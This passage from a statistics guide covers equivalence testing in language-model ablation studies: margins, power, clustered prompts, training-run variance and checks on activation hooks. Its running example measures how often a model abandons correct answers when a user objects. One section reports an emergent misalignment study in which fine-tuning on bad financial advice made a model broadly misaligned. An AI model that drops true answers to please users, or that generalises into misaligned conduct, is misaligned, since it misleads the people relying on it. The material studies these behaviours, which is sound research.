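A researcher who repeats a published study and finds no effect may want to know whether the new result contradicts the old one, but the original researchers have rarely said what would count against their finding. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed setting the smallest effect of interest to the effect size that the original study had a 33 percent chance of detecting. If the new results rule out an effect that large, any remaining effect is too small for the original study to have detected reliably.

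Simonsohn's small telescopes approach takes its name from an analogy. Suppose an astronomer with a small telescope reports a planet, and a colleague with a larger one sees nothing there. The planet may still exist, but the first astronomer probably did not see it, since anything visible through the small telescope should also be visible through the larger one.

If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, the margin is about 1.52 times the original standard error. The Qwen2.5-7B result has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a replication should test whether the fall is smaller than 2.8 points. The test is one-sided because a rise of any size would also contradict the original finding. If the true effect were zero, a replication with 2.5 times as many questions as the original would have about an 80 percent chance of passing.

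*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a slightly more lenient version, which uses the smallest estimate that could have been significant in the original study. Here that would be about 3.5 points.

Both versions test the earlier evidence without showing that the remaining effect is unimportant. Their margins depend entirely on the original study's precision. If 400 prompts give a standard error of 1.5 points, an original study with 40 prompts would lead to a margin of about 7 points, and one with 40,000 prompts to about 0.2. The first margin is too wide to rule out effects that most researchers would care about, and the second is so narrow that trivial effects count as important.

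### Measurement noise

Some researchers base the margin on how much their measurements vary when nothing of interest has changed. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small network that takes over when a robot arm stalls does better than a simple script that moves the arm back to an earlier position. The model controlling the robot chooses its actions partly at random, so its success rate varies between rounds of testing. The team used an early estimate of this variation to set a margin of 5 points.

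The estimate was too low. Sheng and colleagues later ran eleven rounds with the same code and starting conditions, and the success rates spanned 14.5 points. The margin was also 37 percent of the only clear benefit they found, a 13.5-point gain from the network on one task. They use "equivalent" to mean "not distinguishable at the resolution of this benchmark".

This wording is accurate, but the method is flawed because noisier measurements widen the margin and let larger effects count as negligible. Noise should instead increase the standard error, making it harder for a noisy study to pass. A range of 14.5 points over eleven rounds suggests a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the rounds vary independently, two rounds with the same unmodified robot would differ by more than 5 points over 40 percent of the time.

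Sheng and colleagues also compared the gains over an unmodified robot tested in the same round, which cancels much of the variation between rounds. In their main comparison, the network and the script were equivalent in final success rate but not in gain, so they concluded only that they had detected no difference.

Noise is more useful for setting a margin when the researcher also knows the size of a real effect. In *Making two action heads agree*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to make a robot controller's two outputs describe the same route. Both outputs represent the same planned movement in different coordinates, but when there are two good routes around an obstacle, one output may describe the left route while the other describes the right.

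The measure Δ is the rate of disagreement expected if the outputs were independent, minus the observed rate. If both outputs always go left, both rates are zero, so Δ is zero. A controller that has collapsed onto a single route would therefore look as though the method had no effect on coordination.

Sun and colleagues avoid this by dividing Δ by a capacity C, which measures how varied the two outputs' choices are:

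C = 2√(q(1 − q) p(1 − p))

Here q and p are the proportions of movements in which each output goes left. C is 0.5 when both outputs choose each route equally often, and zero when either output always chooses the same route. For one group of nearly collapsed controllers, Δ and C were both 0.022, so the normalized effect was 100 percent even though Δ alone looks negligible. When C is exactly zero, the normalized effect is undefined, so the researcher cannot mistake the collapse for evidence of no effect.

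Sun and colleagues set a margin of 2 percent for this ratio. In control conditions where the true effect was zero by construction, the 90 percent intervals extended at most 1.44 percent from zero, so the margin is wide enough for a true zero to pass. It is also about a third of 5.93 percent, the effect of the weakest method they counted as working. The margin's meaning comes from this second comparison, because the controls alone would show only what the study could measure. Sun and colleagues call the margin prespecified but justify it with measured results, so a reader would want to know whether they chose it before seeing those results.

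A noise threshold can also mislead when the measuring tool is weak. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict a model's errors from its activations, beyond what its confidence already predicted. Carmichael treated correlations of 0.15 or less as undetectable because random and undertrained probes scored near or below that level. In one small model, probes trained on too little data consistently scored near this threshold, but the scores rose well above it with more data. The early scores varied so little that a wrong conclusion of no signal would have looked convincing.

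### The affordable sample and convention

A researcher with a fixed budget can calculate the narrowest margin that the study would probably pass. If the true effect is zero, the study has an 80 percent chance of passing with a margin of about 2.93 standard errors. That margin is 4.4 points with 400 prompts and a standard error of 1.5 points, but it grows to 8.8 points with 100 prompts.

A margin based on the sample size a researcher can afford is hard to justify to readers, even if funders accept it, because an effect does not become less important when the researcher has less money. Such a margin can still help show whether a field's usual studies are large enough. For example, if studies in a field almost never have more than 100 observations, almost none have more than an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. If a large study then rejects effects of that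 size or larger, the field's usual studies are too small to reliably detect any effect that remains.

Convention is the weakest basis for choosing the smallest effect of interest, unless the convention rests on good reasons. Drug regulators can use the same limits for many products because they make the same kind of decision each time. Ablation studies have no such standard, and conventions from other fields may fit them badly. For example, psychologists often call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs 20 percent of the time, the standard deviation is 40 percentage points, so a "small" effect would be 8 points, which is two-fifths of the behaviour in the invented study.

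### Units, baselines and direction

Researchers should usually state a margin in the outcome's own units. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends this because a margin in standard deviations has to be converted using the observed data, which biases the test. In ablation studies, a margin in standard deviations also makes the test more lenient for more disruptive interventions, because the standard deviation rises as more outcomes change. In the 400-prompt result, 36 outcomes changed, so the standard deviation of the change per prompt is about 0.3, and a margin of 0.1 standard deviations is 3 percentage points. If the removal had changed 144 outcomes, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 and the same margin would be 6 percentage points.

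A margin in percentage points still needs to be compared with the baseline. In one multiple-choice test in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B abandoned correct answers under pressure only 4.7 percent of the time. With a margin of 5 points, even eliminating this behaviour would count as a negligible fall. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the margin as a fraction of the baseline, or by requiring a minimum baseline before the study goes ahead.

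Researchers who measure probabilities instead of answers have to choose between probability and log-probability. A fixed change in log-probability is a fixed proportional change in probability. The tolerance of 0.05 that Hardy and Padó used allows a token's probability to fall from 90 to about 85.6 percent, or from 1 to about 0.95 percent. A margin of 3 percentage points would rule out the first of these falls but allow a fall from 4 to 1 percent, which is a change of 1.39 in log-probability.

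Probability is the better scale for measuring how often a model will produce some output. Log-probability is better for measuring how well the model predicts text, including rare words, but a few extreme cases can dominate the average. If one prompt's correct answer falls from 50 percent to 0.01 percent, the average log-probability over 400 prompts falls by 0.02, nearly half of a 0.05 margin, while the average probability falls by only about 0.1 percentage points. Neither scale shows directly whether the model's answer changed, because a 10-point fall can change which answer is most probable if it starts from 55 percent but not if it starts from 95 percent.

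A difference that is negligible on one scale may not be negligible on another. Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared three of their designs on three multiple-choice benchmarks. With a margin of 2 percentage points in accuracy, only one of the nine comparisons passed the equivalence test. The design with the lowest loss did worst on two of the benchmarks. Because the models scored near chance, these results are weak evidence that the designs differ, but they do not support extending the claim of equivalence from loss to accuracy.

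The two limits of a margin need not be the same distance from zero. Regulators' range of 80 to 125 percent is uneven in percentage points but symmetric as a ratio, since 80 percent is 1 divided by 1.25. If a rise in giving up is worse than a fall, a researcher might set limits of −3 and +2 points. The 400-prompt result, with an interval from −2.97 to +1.97, would then pass. The developer in the cost example needs only the upper limit and can run a single one-sided test.

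Uneven limits need a reason based on the research question. Otherwise, a researcher who expects a decrease could simply set a wider limit on that side.

### A margin for the invented study

The 3-point margin in the invented study can come from the two-step method. Suppose that in earlier work on other questions, the researcher added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to change its answer only if the user gives a reason. The added sentence lowered the rate of giving up by 9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 12. The cautious estimate of this effect is the lower end of that interval, 6 points.

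Removing a direction at every layer is harder than adding a sentence and more likely to have side effects. The researcher therefore decides that a direction is worth pursuing only if removing it has at least half the sentence's effect of 6, which sets the limit at 3. The same limit applies to a rise, because a direction that prevents the model from giving up would be just as interesting as one that makes it give up.

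Other results suggest that 3 points is a reasonable choice. It is smaller than the 4.8-point effect in Qwen2.5-7B and the 5.1-point effect that Gupta and colleagues produced in Llama-3.1-8B, where they lowered the rate of giving up by moving an instruction about the reply's format from the user's objection to the original question. A study that passes at 3 points would rule out effects of either size.

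The 3-point margin is still 15 percent of the model's original rate of giving up, which is too wide to support a claim that the direction plays no part. It is also too wide for the developer who loses money if the rate rises by more than 2 points. Even if the true effect is zero, 400 prompts are too few to make the test likely to pass at this margin. The researcher should test more prompts rather than widen the margin to 4.4 points, which would ignore the reason for choosing 3.

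### What a reader should demand of a stated margin

A reader should first look for the margin. The abstract of *Are You Sure You're Sure?* states that an equivalence test "confirms no effect" on Qwen3-4B but doesn't give the margin, so a reader of the abstract cannot tell whether the test excluded effects above 1 point or only those above 10. Gupta and colleagues otherwise have a good rule, which is to support every null result with either an equivalence test against a margin set in advance or a Bayes factor.

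The paper should also say why effects smaller than the margin do not matter and when the researchers chose the margin. Readers can quickly check the reason by comparing the margin with an effect that the same researchers treat as real.

| Study | Margin | Effect treated as real | Margin as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented study | 3 points | 9 points, from adding a sentence to the prompt | 33 percent |
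| Sun and colleagues | 2 percent | 5.93 percent, from the weakest working method | 34 percent |
| Sheng and colleagues | 5 points | 13.5 points, from the trained network | 37 percent |
| Guo and colleagues | 5 points | 5.7 points, from telling models how many steps to take | 88 percent |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | 0.03 loss | 0.033 loss, from the standard router | 91 percent |

No fixed share is correct, but a share close to 100 percent means the researchers are calling one effect negligible and another of almost the same size real. The shares in the table use the best estimates of the known effect, and a cautious estimate would make them higher. For the invented study, the share would be 50 percent.

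A reader also needs to know whether the margin applies to an average or to each case within it. Sheng and colleagues replaced the part of their system that detects a stalled robot with a simple timer. Averaged over three tasks, the success rate fell by 2.2 points, and the change passed the equivalence test. On one task it fell by 4.8 points, with a 95 percent interval for the change of −8.5 to −1.2. They had planned the equivalence test only for the average and do not claim equivalence for the separate tasks. A reader who cares about one task or one kind of prompt needs an equivalence test of that case.

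Finally, readers who disagree with the margin should be able to apply their own. Ternovtsii and Bilak report their results at margins of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. Sun and colleagues report the exclusion bound, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of their interval. It is the smallest margin at which the data would have shown equivalence, and for the 400-prompt result it is 2.97 points. Researchers calculate this bound after seeing the data, so it cannot replace a margin chosen in advance. But a reader who considers 2.5 points important can see from it that the study has not ruled out an effect of that size.

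## How many prompts and runs an equivalence claim needs

With a 3-point margin, the 400-prompt study had only about a 28 percent chance of passing the equivalence test, even if removing the direction had no effect. Researchers can calculate this chance, called the test's power, before they run a study, and use the same calculation to decide how many prompts to test.

### Power when the true effect is zero

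For the 90 percent interval to lie inside the margin, the estimate E must fall between two limits:

−M + 1.645 SE < E < M − 1.645 SE

If the true effect is zero, E is roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of SE. With Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, the power is:

power = 2Φ(M/SE − 1.645) − 1

In the 400-prompt study, M is 3 points and SE is 1.5, so the power is 2Φ(0.355) − 1, or about 28 percent. Power is this low because the estimate had to fall within 0.53 points of zero, and its standard error is nearly three times that. With a 2-point margin, no estimate could have passed, because the interval extends 1.645 SE, or 2.47 points, on each side of the estimate.

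To find the sample size, let s be the standard deviation of the paired difference for one prompt, so that SE = s/√n. Solving for n gives:

n = (z₁₋α + z₍₁₊power₎⸝₂)² s² / M²

Here z_q is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. The first z is 1.645 for tests at the 5 percent level. For 80 percent power, the second is 1.282, the value for q = 0.90, because the 20 percent chance of failure is split equally between estimates that are too high and too low.

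In the invented study, s² is about 0.09, which is almost exactly the share of prompts whose outcome changed (36 of 400). The researcher therefore needs:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.09 / 0.03² ≈ 856 prompts

A 2-point margin needs about 1,930 prompts and a 1-point margin about 7,700, since halving the margin quadruples the required sample. The first figure agrees with a table in Lakens, which lists 1,713 observations in each of two independent groups for a margin of 0.1 standard deviations. A paired study needs half that number of pairs.

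The z for 80 percent power in an ordinary test for a difference, 0.842, is too small for this formula, but *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses it for TOST. Its tables give the number of test questions needed to show that a compressed model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, is as accurate as the original. If the two models are equally accurate, the numbers listed for 80 percent power provide only about 60 percent, and would have to be about 39 percent larger to reach 80. In the invented study, the same mistake would give 618 prompts instead of 856.

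The correction does not change Singh's main finding that the required sample depends on how often individual outcomes change, so a harder benchmark does not necessarily need more questions. Compression typically changed whether the model was right on 14 percent of questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but on 4.8 percent in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. MMLU therefore needs almost three times as many questions for the same margin. In one comparison of two compression methods on 1,000 arithmetic problems, accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but 17.7 percent of the outcomes changed. The corrected formula requires about 3,800 problems for a 2-point margin in that comparison.

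### Power when the true effect is small

An ablation's true effect is seldom exactly zero, so a researcher who plans for zero is being optimistic. If the true effect is δ, the power is:

power = Φ((M − δ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((M + δ)/SE − 1.645) − 1

As δ approaches either limit of the margin, the estimates shift with it and more of the intervals cross that limit. The table uses a 3-point margin and the same variance as before.

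| True effect | Power with 856 prompts | Prompts for 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80 percent | 856 |
| 0.5 points | 75 percent | 960 |
| 1 point | 61 percent | 1,390 |
| 2 points | 25 percent | 5,560 |

An effect of 2 points is negligible by the researcher's own definition, but a study with 856 prompts would fail to establish equivalence three times out of four. The researcher should plan for the largest effect that seems likely, or accept that the test may fail because of a real effect that is inside the margin.

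### Repeated replies to one prompt

Suppose the researcher in the invented study samples ten replies per prompt in each condition instead of one, with some randomness in the wording. This gives 4,000 pairs of replies, but they aren't independent, because the ten results from one prompt will resemble each other. For example, removing the direction may affect replies to a question about an obscure date but not to one about a capital city.

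Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of replies per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results from the same prompt. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be equally informative. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name, ρ was 0.258 and m was 20. The design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 replies were as informative as about 407 independent ones.

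If ρ is 0.5 in the invented study, the design effect is 5.5, and the 4,000 pairs give only as much information as 727 independent pairs. A researcher who ignored this would report a standard error less than half its true size. Sampling more replies per prompt would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 800 here. If a single pair of replies still had a standard deviation of 0.3, the study would need an effective sample size of 856, so it would need more than 400 prompts, however many replies were sampled for each.

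Measured correlations are often higher than 0.5. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.95 when models attempted the same coding problems repeatedly. Repeated ratings from language model graders are also correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same item ten times and found that, on one benchmark, the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

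These are correlations between scores, whereas a paired study needs the correlation between differences. A persuasive objection may make the model give up in both conditions. This makes the scores correlated, but the effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. *Who Gets Named* makes a similar point about comparing models that all answer the same prompts, where the usual design effect would correct in the wrong direction. The simplest solution is to average the scores for each prompt in each condition, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error from the 400 differences.

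Prompts can also resemble each other. If the researcher combines 40 questions with ten wordings of the objection, the 400 prompts may contain little more information than 40. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of such overlap on arithmetic problems generated from templates. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Qiu closely predicted the ratio between these from pilot data on other questions, so a researcher can estimate the loss of precision before the main study.

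*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a clustered standard error for grouped prompts. This adds a term to the ordinary standard error for how far results in the same group deviate from the average together. The term is close to zero if results within a group are unrelated, and if they are identical, each group counts as one observation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small.

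### An equivalence result that depended on the unit

Nadaf had to withdraw an equivalence claim in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* for this reason. The study is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful, so the differences in activations reflected the description. From these differences Nadaf extracted a persona subspace, a small set of directions. After training on bad advice, 27.7 percent of the model's replies were broadly misaligned. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout that training reduced the rate to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow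 behaviour. Removing a random subspace left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona direction to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of replies.

Another experiment, the separability probe, tested whether an edit could reduce the original model's tendency towards misalignment without reducing its ability to portray bad characters. Nadaf found a direction for the misaligned disposition, subtracted the part it shared with directions for quoting villains, and removed the rest from the weights at three layers. For each outcome, Nadaf compared the log-probabilities of two fixed continuations before and after the edit. The statistic was the fall in the misalignment score minus the fall in the portrayal score, so a selective edit would give a large positive value. The estimate was −0.23, with a p-value of 0.43.

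Before the run, Nadaf set an equivalence band of 0.4 standard deviations on either side of zero. The misalignment test had 195 rows, and when Nadaf treated them as independent, the 95 percent interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, inside the band. But the rows came from only 75 prompts, each paired with two or three alternative continuations. When Nadaf grouped the rows by prompt, the interval extended below the band's lower limit, and the minimum detectable effect rose from 0.335 standard deviations to more than 0.4. The portrayal test also had repeated items, with 120 rows that came from 24 items in five framings each.

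Nadaf therefore withdrew the bound and kept the weaker conclusion that the study had not detected a selective effect. A table caption in the appendix still describes the row-level result as equivalence, so someone who read only the table would think the study made the stronger claim. The mistake could have been far larger elsewhere in the study, where one set of 5,200 graded replies came from only eight questions.

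### Which variation a claim has to include

A standard error should include the variation across whatever the claim generalizes over. *GYROval* and Nadaf both treat the prompt as the unit of analysis, which is right for claims about prompts of a certain kind, but a claim that generalizes over something else needs a different unit.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from sampling a model's outputs and noise from choosing the questions. For a claim about only a fixed set of questions, only the noise from output sampling matters, and more replies per question will reduce it. The invented study has none, since a rerun would give the same replies. The fall from 80 to 78 abandoned answers is therefore exact for those 400 prompts, and the standard error of 1.5 points applies only to the claim about other prompts like them.

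When the model samples its words, the researcher can reduce noise by using the same random numbers in both conditions. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that this can reduce the number of samples needed to compare two models.

Guo and colleagues tested the longer-reasoning prompt for equivalence using the average results of three runs, which differed only because the servers running the models do not always give identical outputs. Such a test shows that the average difference is repeatable on those puzzles but provides little information about other puzzles, which a general claim must also cover. They concede that a paired test on 5,000 individual puzzles would have been stronger and needed no more model calls. They could not run it because they had not recorded which results in the two conditions belonged to the same puzzle.

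A claim that the studied direction does no more than an arbitrary one needs several random directions. Nadaf drew only one random subspace for the training experiment and repeated the training three times with it, so the results do not show how much random subspaces differ. With k random draws, ranking the studied direction among them can give a p-value no lower than 1/(k + 1), which is 17 percent for five draws and 4.8 percent for 20. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses 20 draws for each comparison and treats the rankings as descriptive, not as a significance test.

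Fewer draws can be enough if they give similar results. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, and its main standardized effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 across them. The researcher must also decide what counts as an arbitrary direction. *SteerCheck* (2026) draws some from the whole activation space and others from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most. It builds a third kind from the same examples as the studied direction, but randomly chooses the sign of each example's contribution. A direction could stand out from the first kind but not from the other two.

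| Claim | What the researcher must repeat |
|---|---|
| The removal has a negligible effect on these exact prompts | Sampled replies, if the model chooses words at random |
| The removal has a negligible effect on prompts of this kind | Prompts, ideally from many separate questions or templates |
| The direction matters no more than an arbitrary one | Random directions, as well as prompts |
| Two training methods produce equivalent models | Training runs, and also prompts if the claim extends to new ones |

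Researchers who study a single released model do not need more training runs if they limit their claim to that model. But if they compare separately trained models, resampling the prompts cannot show how the result would change with another training run. For one such comparison, Nadaf added the variance between training runs to the variance between prompts.

### The cost of training runs

Training runs are expensive, so studies that need them often have only two or three. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined one such study, Knopov's earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs of each. The study measured AUROC, which here is the probability that the model gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one. The methods differed by 0.0056, which was within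 the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test failed with a p-value of 0.33. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043.

In simulations with the observed variation between runs, the study's two runs per method showed equivalence only about 3 percent of the time, even when the methods were identical. Knopov and Shvai calculated that 80 percent power requires about 12 runs per method. They used the formula for prompts, but replaced s² with twice the variance between runs because the two groups of runs are independent. The formula gives 11, and allowing for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from so few runs raises this to 12. If the true difference were 0.0056, as observed, 12 runs per method would give only 36 percent power, and reaching 80 percent would take about 42.

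Testing each model on more images would not solve the problem, because the trained models differ. How much they differ also depends on the task. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 versions of the language model BERT, each trained from a different random start. The standard deviation of accuracy between versions was 0.2 points on one language task and 6.1 points on another. On the second task, showing equivalence within a 1-point margin would take 636 runs per method.

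Knopov and Shvai warn against relying on the formula for designs with fewer than five runs per method. With two runs, it predicted almost no chance of passing in cases where the simulated rate reached 18 percent. This happens because two runs are sometimes very similar by chance, which makes the standard error look small. With three runs, the formula sometimes overestimated the chance of passing and sometimes underestimated it. They recommend at least five runs even when the formula gives a smaller number.

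Five runs can still give a misleading result if training occasionally fails outright. Most sets of five would contain no failures, so the study could pass the equivalence test far more than 5 percent of the time even when the methods differ by more than the margin. Researchers should therefore check for failed runs and report how often they occur, though a few successful runs cannot rule out a rare failure.

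The estimate of 12 runs is very rough because it depends on a variance estimated from four runs. The data are compatible with a requirement anywhere from four runs to thousands. Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method to get a better estimate. They tested this with 1,000 trained copies of a small image classifier, using five pilot runs per method and a target of 80 percent power. The resulting studies passed only 66 percent of the time at one margin and 60 percent at another, because most pilots underestimated the variance. Using the upper 80 percent confidence limit for the variance raised these rates to 80 and 78 percent, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

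The same precaution helps when planning the number of prompts. Suppose the researcher in the invented study runs a pilot with 100 prompts and sees nine outcomes change. Planning with 9 percent gives 856 prompts for the main study, while planning with the upper 80 percent confidence limit, about 12 percent, gives about 1,140. The main study should use new prompts. If it reused the pilot data, the same results would determine both the sample size and the verdict, and the test's 5 percent error rate might no longer hold.

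## How to check that the intervention was delivered and the outcome could change

An equivalence test can pass because the intervention never took place. Suppose the researcher in the invented study tests 856 prompts, but the removal code never runs. The model always picks the most probable next token, so its replies are identical in both conditions. The estimated effect and its standard error are zero, so the result falls within any equivalence margin. The same happens if the code works but the model never gives up an answer in either condition.

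To rule out these failures, researchers should first test the code, then measure the size of the change inside the model, and finally confirm that the outcome can change. They can do all of this on pilot prompts before the main study.

### Testing the code

Researchers usually edit activations with a hook, a function that runs whenever the computation reaches the part of the model it is attached to. A hook can run without errors and still change the wrong thing, as Huang found in existing code for removing single attention heads.

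GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each layer, and each head produces its own list of numbers, z. The attention block joins the 12 lists and multiplies them by a weight matrix called the output projection. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's list by its own matrix W and adding the results:

output = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

To remove head 3, a researcher has to set z₃ to zero before this step, which deletes W₃z₃ and leaves the other 11 terms unchanged. The faulty code instead set one twelfth of the output's entries to zero. Each entry is a sum over all 12 heads, so the code deleted a small part of every head's contribution and left most of head 3's in place.

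Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two versions was 0.057, and their top five heads had none in common. The mismatch recurred in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, where the correlation was 0.001. A researcher using the faulty version could easily have reported a null result for a head that matters.

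Huang's corrected code runs tests before the experiment to confirm that the hook zeroes exactly the chosen head's numbers, leaves the other heads' numbers unchanged, and restores the original output when detached. The tests also show that the faulty hook changes the model's output without changing any z, so a changed output is not enough to show that the right edit took place.

Another useful test is to run the edit at zero strength. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) added a direction associated with fear to a model that judges from photographs whether earthquake-damaged buildings are safe. Before any analysis, Zhou confirmed that attaching the hook at zero strength left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. This shows that the hook itself doesn't change the output, but it cannot reveal an edit in the wrong place, because adding nothing has no effect anywhere.

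A hook left attached by mistake can also produce a false null result. If it is still active during the next run, which is meant to be unmodified, the researcher compares two edited models and finds no difference. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) guards against this by comparing every edited run with a fresh run of the original model and checking afterwards that the hook is gone.

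Researchers also need to check when the hook acts. A language model usually processes the whole prompt in one pass, stores the results, and then makes one pass for each new token after the first. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, the hooks edited the processing of the prompt but not the later generation steps, whereas the hooks in Zhou's main experiments edited both. Researchers can check this simply by counting how often the hook runs. If a model with 32 layers writes a 50-token reply, a hook at every layer should run 1,600 times. If it runs only 32 times, it has edited only the processing of the prompt.

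### Measuring the change inside the model

Correct code can still make a change that is too small to matter. When a researcher removes a direction d of length one from an activation h, the size of the change relative to the activation is:

relative change = |h · d| / |h|

After the edit, h′ · d should be zero apart from rounding error. The researcher should measure it at every layer, because later layers can add the direction back. Tagliabue and colleagues detected their incomplete removals this way.

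The size of an edit as a percentage of the activation's length is hard to interpret without a natural difference to compare it with. In Zhou's model, the activations were about 244 to 391 units long at the edited layers. The fear direction, the difference between the average activations for frightening and neutral scenes, was 33 to 59 units long. Zhou added half of this direction, which was about 7 percent of the activation's length but half the average difference between a neutral scene and a frightening one.

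*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses a different kind of delivery check. Ferrara, who ran the study, tested whether models can report that someone has altered their activations, and found that they could not. To check that the alteration was delivered, Ferrara trained a probe to distinguish altered from unaltered activations at the edited layer. The probe was right 95.8 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0 percent in Mistral-7B, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes at the later layers Ferrara tested made no errors on 48 held-out examples, so the alteration was still present close to the point where the model writes its answer. Ferrara's rule was to drop any site where the probe did little better than guessing, since a null result there would mean little.

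A probe can show that an edit is present but not that the model uses it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), researchers replaced a model's activation at one layer with the activation from a run that led to a different answer. The edit was as large as a natural difference between two runs, but it barely changed the answer, with less than 2 percent of the effect of making the replacement at all the remaining layers. A null result from an edit at one layer therefore supports a conclusion about that layer only.

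Researchers should decide what size of edit is acceptable before they see its effect on the outcome. Otherwise, someone hoping for a null result could choose a size that happens to do nothing. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* screens each planned edit using only the model's natural activations and the requested change. If an edit fails the screen, the protocol does not allow researchers to save the experiment by making the edit larger or loosening the tolerance.

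### Choosing the replacement value

Removing a component means replacing its output with something else, and the choice of replacement can determine whether an effect appears. One researcher studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B that activates when a word or phrase repeats. Zeroing one attention head lowered the feature's activation by 57 percent. Replacing the head's output with its average raised the activation by 7 percent, so the apparent link between the head and the feature disappeared.

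The researcher's explanation was that the head had never output exactly zero during training, so the rest of the network responded unpredictably. But mean ablation may instead have left the head's contribution to the feature in place. The average came from the same repetitive sequences that the researcher used for the test, so if the head contributes equally to the feature on all of them, the average includes that contribution.

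The same problem could easily arise in the invented study, where every prompt contains a user's objection. Suppose the activations average 9 units along the direction on these prompts but only 2 on ordinary prompts without an objection.

| Replacement | Position along the direction afterwards | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing from this direction, though 0 is lower than usual |
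| Average over the 400 objection prompts | 9 | Whatever the objection prompts have in common |
| Average over ordinary prompts | 2 | A signal typical of text with no objection |
| Resampled from another objection prompt | Varies around 9 | The common part, plus misleading details from the other prompt |
| Optimised constant | Wherever predictions change least | Whatever a single fixed value can convey |

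If the direction represents the presence of an objection, replacing its value with the average over the 400 prompts would change little. The researcher would get a null result even if this direction were the only reason the model gave up its answers. Using the average over ordinary prompts would test that possibility better. Researchers who use mean ablation should therefore report which prompts they averaged over.

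Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a model. Deletion is the loss of information about the current prompt. Spoofing is the addition of false information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put it in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

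a* = arg minₐ E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the original model's prediction for prompt x, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E is the average over prompts.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss with the optimised constant was 11.1 percent of the loss with zero, 33.0 percent of that with the average and 17.7 percent of that with a resampled value. Most of the loss measured by the usual methods therefore came from spoofing.

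Zero and the average are both constants, so neither can give a lower expected loss than the optimised constant. Resampling cannot either, because its expected loss is an average over many constants. If zeroing a component leaves the model's predictions almost unchanged, the optimised constant must do so too, but the optimised constant can have little effect even when zeroing has a large one. This argument applies only to a loss that measures how much the predictions change. The rate at which the model gives up can rise on some prompts and fall on others, so a small change in that rate under zero ablation is weak evidence about the change under another replacement. A researcher who uses an optimised constant should fit it on separate prompts, because the fitting selects the value with the smallest visible effect.

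The choice of replacement value matters less when a component's average output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation on small sets of units that respond to grammar. The effects of the two methods had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models with average activations near zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing weights with the average of their whole matrix had nearly the same effect as zeroing them, because that average was tiny. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

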